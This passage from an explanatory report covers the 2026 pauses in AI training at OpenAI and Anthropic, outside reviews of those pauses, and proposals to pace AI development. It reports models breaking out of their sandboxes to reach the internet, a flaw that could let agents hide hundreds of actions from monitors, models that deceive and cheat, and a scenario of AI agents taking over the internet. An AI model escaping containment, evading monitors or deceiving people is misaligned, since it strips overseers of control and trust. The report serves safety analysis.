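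The hazard may also have grown. New AI models get better at finding flaws in their sandboxes, whereas the hot gas inside a shuttle booster did not become more capable of getting through the joint. A repair that holds for one model may fail for the next even if staff follow every rule. OpenAI had warned in August that its models' capabilities were advancing quickly, and it considered Astra's hacking skills potentially critical.

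Still, this doesn't establish that greater capability caused the September incident. OpenAI could test that explanation by running the model from the July incident in the September sandbox, with the internet disconnected. If the older model found the same gap, the repair was inadequate from the start. If only newer models found it, that would be evidence that the repair was adequate for the older model but not for more capable ones.

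Better detection makes it harder to compare incidents before and after the pause. A model first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, 54 days before the alert that led OpenAI to uncover the July incident. OpenAI disclosed the September incident within five days. Some of the earlier misbehaviour might never have been found without the July investigation, so a similar number of reported incidents after the pause could still mean fewer actual ones.

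OpenAI had fewer models running while much of its work was on hold, so there were fewer chances for incidents. The absence of reported incidents between 20 July and 20 September therefore overstates how much safer its systems had become. A fair measure would count incidents per hour of model activity and use the same monitors throughout.

Drift could still become a problem later. In another case, OpenAI stopped using a model internally after problems emerged, then gradually restored limited access. IT Brief UK reports that the company later adjusted its new controls to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This may have been sensible, because people tend to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms. OpenAI said it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since limited use resumed. But each such adjustment makes the controls more likely to miss a real problem, so OpenAI should measure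 how many dangerous actions they miss as well as how often they interrupt harmless ones.

### The delay to Anthropic's next model

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks. Anthropic wants the time to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended, and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

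Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision, so the delay is closer to planned maintenance than to the other pauses, most of which followed known failures. Any later improvement is also somewhat less likely to be a return to the average, although the announcement came after a summer of incidents.

Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to projects that include alignment. This could achieve more than six weeks of waiting would, especially if the employees stay on those projects after pretraining begins. If they return in January, the company will have fewer people working on safety just as it starts training a more capable model.

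The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026). This gives staff time to find problems before the model can affect its successors. The rule applies to each new model, so it does not depend on people remembering the last accident. But the wait may end before staff find a problem, and the company will be most tempted to shorten it when a rival is ahead.

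*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on news of the delay. Anthropic had been listed on the stock market for only 11 days, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). One day's rise can't show how shareholders would react to a longer delay or to a competitor taking Anthropic's customers.

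### New models kept arriving

Both companies released new models that autumn despite the pauses. Astra was unreleased when OpenAI slowed its development on 7 August. By November, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from the same series, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the two best models available. Fable 5.2 was a successor to Fable 5, which customers had been using in August.

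OpenAI's two training pauses lasted at most about 25 days in total, though the hold on its largest run was longer. Reuters reported that OpenAI's most advanced models were training again in October, but it is unclear whether that included the largest run. Anthropic's latest delay can only affect a later release, not models already on sale, and staff may recover some of the time if they improve the training methods while they wait.

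These releases show that the commercial race continued around the pauses, so any safeguard that slowed training soon had to compete with work on the next product. They do not prove that the companies resumed too early. A short pause may be enough to fix a known fault, and a company can sell one model while holding back training on another.

### Who decided when work could resume

The table shows the main stoppages and their terms.

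| Stoppage | Duration | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to RL environments | About a month from April | Each repaired environment had to pass a new review |
| Anthropic: usual work of reassigned staff | From April; most teams finished by early summer | Each team had to meet exit criteria |
| OpenAI: RL training on models intended for release | Two weeks from late July | Stronger sandboxes and wider monitoring |
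| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | Still on hold on 26 August | More evidence about safeguards and model behaviour |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | A new monitor, and manual review for some |
| OpenAI: training of its most advanced models | At most 11 days, until 1 October | Closing the gap and more red-teaming |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | A later start date, to allow time for security and alignment work |

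Several of these pauses had restart conditions that staff could test, an advantage over a one-day stand-down. But the companies set the conditions themselves and decided whether they had met them. No outside body appears to have had the power to refuse a restart, a power the FAA used when it kept the 737 MAX grounded.

Most of what is known about the pauses comes from the companies, including how long the pauses lasted, how many people the companies moved, the cost of monitoring and the repairs they made. Both companies disclosed failures that reflected badly on them. Outsiders have checked the repairs less closely than the models' behaviour.

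For the July incident, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to help confirm its understanding of events. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also investigated the models' behaviour, spending a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their work provides independent evidence of what went wrong, but it came out almost a month before the September incident and could not confirm that the later repairs worked.

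On 22 October, METR and Redwood disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this. The review shows that outsiders can find problems in the monitoring OpenAI now relies on, but not how secure the systems were after the October restart, because the weaknesses may have existed before either pause.

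METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on what Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access to Anthropic's internal data for two reviews published on 5 November. The reviews examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faster progress leaves less time to improve safeguards between models. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

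Readers cannot fully check that judgement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that information was missing.

Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. It covers how the models behaved, not whether the summer's repairs last. Checking that would require another review after the new model has been training for some time.

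## Proposals for a time-limited pause in AI development

OpenAI and Anthropic set their own terms when they paused work in 2026. Since 2023, researchers, employees, executives and politicians have proposed halts that would cover several or all companies. Many supporters now talk about "pacing" AI, which usually means slowing the development of the most capable models without stopping it.

The table compares the main proposals. By December 2026 none of the joint ones had taken effect. Anthropic had agreed to follow the 14-day wait, but only as an experiment.

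| Proposal | Who would stop | What would stop | How long | What would end it | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | All AI companies | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | A date, with new safety rules ready by then | Independent experts |
| Coordinated pausing, 2023 | A developer whose model fails a safety test, then the others | Related research and development | Not fixed | Meeting safety thresholds | Developers, a shared auditor or a regulator |
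| Anthropic's joint pause, June 2026 | Several leading developers | Frontier development | Not fixed | Not settled | Not settled |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Developers of the most advanced AI | Development of those systems | Not fixed | New federal safety rules | A new federal department |
| Conditional pause, November 2026 | One leading company | Frontier training, and perhaps other work on capabilities | A trial period | Rivals' failure to follow | The company, at first |
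| Waiting period, November 2026 | All frontier companies | Use of a much more capable model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first | A date, which an agency could put back | A qualified agency |
| Anthropic's experiment, November 2026 | Anthropic | The same use of its new models | 14 days | A date | Anthropic |

### The six-month letter and test-based pauses

About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted time to write shared safety rules and set up independent oversight. No leading developer stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new AI company, xAI, that July.

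In 2025 the institute published another letter, which more than 50,000 people signed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The signatories called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. The ban would end when these conditions are met rather than on a set date, but nobody has defined how much agreement would be enough.

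*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the related research and notify the other developers, who would pause similar work. They would then study the problem, add safeguards and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. Compliance could rest on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor or a law.

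The scheme is like grounding every aircraft of a type after one is found to have a fault. Rival companies' models differ, but they tend to gain similar abilities at about the same time, so a danger found in one may also exist in the others. The tests must also be safe, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The company removed that commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would still delay a dangerous model while it had a lead over its rivals, but it could go ahead once it lost that lead.

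On 4 June, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or pause frontier development together, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own software.

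Anthropic argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but accomplish much less than a joint one. OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta and Mistral did not immediately say whether they would join, according to The Nightly's *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control* (2026). A joint pause would need rules for starting and ending it, a way to verify that rivals had stopped, and someone to oversee it. The Next Web noted that none of these existed.

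### From pausing to pacing

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They wanted the option to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The total had reached 1,324 when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about the letter.

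Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's general position within hours.

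Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These measures may help companies and governments exchange information, but they do not provide a way to slow development.

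### The 60- to 90-day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes a waiting period that was not in Amodei's September essay. Under the proposed law, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The restriction would not cover other uses, such as safety research.

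Anthropic's version of a pause lasts 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) criticises Amodei for being unwilling to pause for longer without guarantees that competitors will do the same.

The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei wants Congress to adopt. He would also let the government block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and would let most state laws go further than the federal one. In December, this was still an outline for legislation, and Amodei continued to call a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he did not state a test for reaching that conclusion.

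### The bill in Congress

The proposal with the strongest legal force is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying such systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that violators could in some cases face up to 20 years in prison.

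Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and had not become law by December. Lotz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing.

Unlike the voluntary proposals, the bill would let a body outside the companies refuse permission. But the pause would end once the department had written its rules, and the department could write weak rules quickly or spend years on strict ones.

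### Why supporters want more time

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. Current models can deceive people, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study this behaviour directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

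This argument suits a company that did not pause in 2023. It also leaves out work that did not depend on stronger models, such as setting up the independent oversight that the letter's signatories wanted.

Supporters also think the danger is growing quickly. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months of his September essay, a group of AI agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet. Altman wants time for society to strengthen its defences. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the expected acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

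Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a slowdown of a year or two is not nearly enough. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. Their disagreement with Amodei about how long a slowdown should last therefore depends largely on how hard alignment is, which nobody can yet measure.

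### Whether rivals would continue

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a joint pause is worth 6 to a company, racing while its rival pauses is worth 10, racing while its rival also races is worth 3, and pausing alone is worth 0. The company does better by racing whether or not its rival pauses, so somebody would have to enforce a joint pause.

The result changes if the company thinks racing carries a 50% chance of a disaster that would destroy everything it values. Racing is now worth 5 if its rival pauses and 1.5 if its rival races. The company therefore prefers to pause if its rival pauses (6 against 5) but to race if its rival races (1.5 against 0). Two companies with these preferences mainly need proof that the other has stopped. The executives' warnings suggest they see the situation this way, though their actions are better evidence of their views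 than their statements are.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading company test whether its rivals are willing to pause. The company would stop frontier training on its own terms, move staff to alignment and product work, and resume if the others did not follow. If the attempt failed, the company would lose some of its lead. But Irving thinks it is not necessarily easier to get companies to promise to pause if their rivals do, because each would have to judge ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing.

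The blogger Scott Alexander opposes campaigns that focus on getting companies or their employees to stop unilaterally. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says he would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments, or failing that, a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. If both fail, he wants careful companies to stay ahead and use their lead to make a powerful model safer, releasing it just before less careful rivals catch up.

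In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that Scott Alexander's plan is functionally the same as racing. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. Alexander's plan also requires a company to give up its lead just when that lead is most valuable. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company will sometimes give up a little time, but it is weak evidence that a company would give up months.

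### China and the American lead

David Sacks, a former Trump official, argues that if American companies slow down, adversaries will catch up. Amodei partly agrees, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead.

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, but he also says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A slowdown long enough for his purpose could therefore use up the whole American lead. He supports tighter controls on exports to China, which might lengthen that lead.

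Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The pause is a bargaining move in this plan, so its value depends heavily on how China responds.

Sanders compares such an agreement to the nuclear treaty between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Verification could be harder for AI, because inspectors can count missiles but may not be able to tell what a data centre is being used for. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei expects the most feasible agreement to be one against uses such as making biological weapons. Shared testing before release would be more difficult, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement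 harder still.

### Progress that builds up during a pause

A pause in training does not stop people from inventing better training methods or buying more chips. Suppose a six-month pause stops the work that normally produces half of a company's progress. The company would still make three months' worth of progress during the pause, so its next model would arrive three months late instead of six. Engineers make a similar objection to code freezes.

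The same problem weakens Amodei's waiting period, because a company can continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly less capable. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Lifland, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland's figures are medians and assume that the wait applies to every improved model.

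| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The total delay can exceed a single waiting period because the wait applies to each new model. Even so, 126 days is well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. The estimates are highly uncertain, and they come from the same model of AI progress, so their agreement does not independently confirm them.

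Häggström's simpler calculation assumes six more generations of models and no progress during any of the 14-day waits. That gives 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate, but he still considers it hopelessly inadequate.

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. But this estimate doesn't include any improvement in security and alignment. A three-day delay with much better defences against theft could be worth more than a three-month delay with no improvements.

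A pause can cover more than training. Lifland favours limiting the computing power companies may use for AI research, which would slow some of the work that a training pause misses. Companies could restart with small training runs, as OpenAI did after its first pause, instead of using all their accumulated improvements at once. Safety research accumulates too, so a better way to align models found during the pause would still be useful after it ended.

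### Antitrust law

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Companies that jointly delayed new models could therefore face legal trouble even if they did it for safety. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett identified this as an obstacle to coordinated pausing, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination will need government support.

Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of steps a company takes by itself, such as letting evaluators in or pausing its own training, but it does not show that rivals can agree on a common limit on how fast they develop AI.

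A law such as the Sanders–Casar bill would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other. Irving's conditional pause also needs no agreement at the start. Sharing safety test results would probably be easier to defend than agreeing on when to release products.

### Self-interest and share sales

Anthropic called for a joint pause days after confidentially filing to go public, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Sceptics saw the warning as a business strategy, because claiming that a product may soon improve itself also makes it sound valuable. A centre at China's Fudan University also drew attention to the timing in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

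Companies could also benefit from rules that new competitors cannot afford to follow. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their proposals would look like a bid for "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself.

These suspicions are reasonable, but a company can have a selfish motive and still be right about a danger. Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Outsiders can judge a company's sincerity better by what it gives up immediately than by guessing its motives. By that standard, Anthropic's evaluators and 14-day wait are better evidence of sincerity than its support for a longer wait that would also bind its rivals.

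### Deciding when to resume

Exit criteria are better than a fixed end date only if people can agree on what counts as safe enough. Some conditions are fairly clear, and investigators can test them, such as whether a sandbox blocks internet access or whether staff can copy a model's weights without permission. It is much harder to show that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tested, particularly if it can recognise a test. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, but would still rather the government made them than the companies.

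Amodei's proposal combines a minimum wait with an agency that could extend it. This would give inspectors some time even if they could not agree on a safety test in advance. The agency would still have to decide when to end the wait, and companies would probably press it to do so.

Embedded evaluators could give such an agency better information. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors represent regulators with legal powers, but the evaluators at Anthropic appear to have no power to stop a training run.

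### How AI differs from earlier cases

Passing a test once is weaker evidence of future safety for a series of AI models than for a repaired aircraft. A grounded aircraft returns to service largely unchanged apart from its repairs, but safeguards that worked on one AI model may fail on the next. This difference limits a comparison by Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, who suggested judging AI as people judge airlines, by whether they run on time and avoid crashes.

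Competition could also make a pause in AI development less effective than the grounding of the 737 MAX. No US airline could keep flying passengers on the grounded plane, and the jets that Airbus went on selling did not share its fault. If one AI company stops, a rival may build a model with the same dangerous capability a few months later, in which case the pause would not have prevented the danger.

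AI companies also have no established outside gatekeeper comparable to the FAA, but US officials have intervened. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These cases show that the government can restrict access to a model, but not that it can decide whether training is safe enough to resume. That decision requires technical staff, access to the companies and a clear legal standard.

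Many earlier stoppages followed an accident that investigators could examine. Engineers could redesign the space shuttle's booster joint because they knew how it had failed. Supporters of an AI pause want to stop development before a catastrophe. This is sensible if the catastrophe could be irreversible, but it means there may be no known fault to repair. Such a pause risks becoming a period of general concern unless companies decide beforehand what work they will do during it.

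### Where a pause would be easier for AI

An AI company that stops training can keep selling its existing models, whereas a grounded airline or closed mine loses output immediately. The AI company's customers lose future improvements, not a service they already use. Investors may still lose a great deal. According to Axios, companies tied to AI make up about 40% of the US stock market's value, and their share prices partly depend on expectations of rapid progress.

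Grounded pilots miss practice, but AI researchers can use a pause to study existing models, repair training environments and try to break their own safeguards. They can also simulate the same dangerous situation thousands of times, whereas shuttle engineers had to learn partly from a small number of real flights.

These tests would also make it easier to measure whether the gains from a pause last. Researchers could give the same tasks to models before the pause, just after it and a year later, and compare how often the models tried to escape or cheat. They would need new tests as well, because models may recognise the old ones or gain abilities that the old ones do not cover.

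Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and they need large numbers of specialised chips. It should therefore be easier to include most of the relevant developers in a pause than it was to reach small building firms through the annual construction stand-down. This advantage may shrink if training becomes cheaper or more companies release models that anyone can download and modify.
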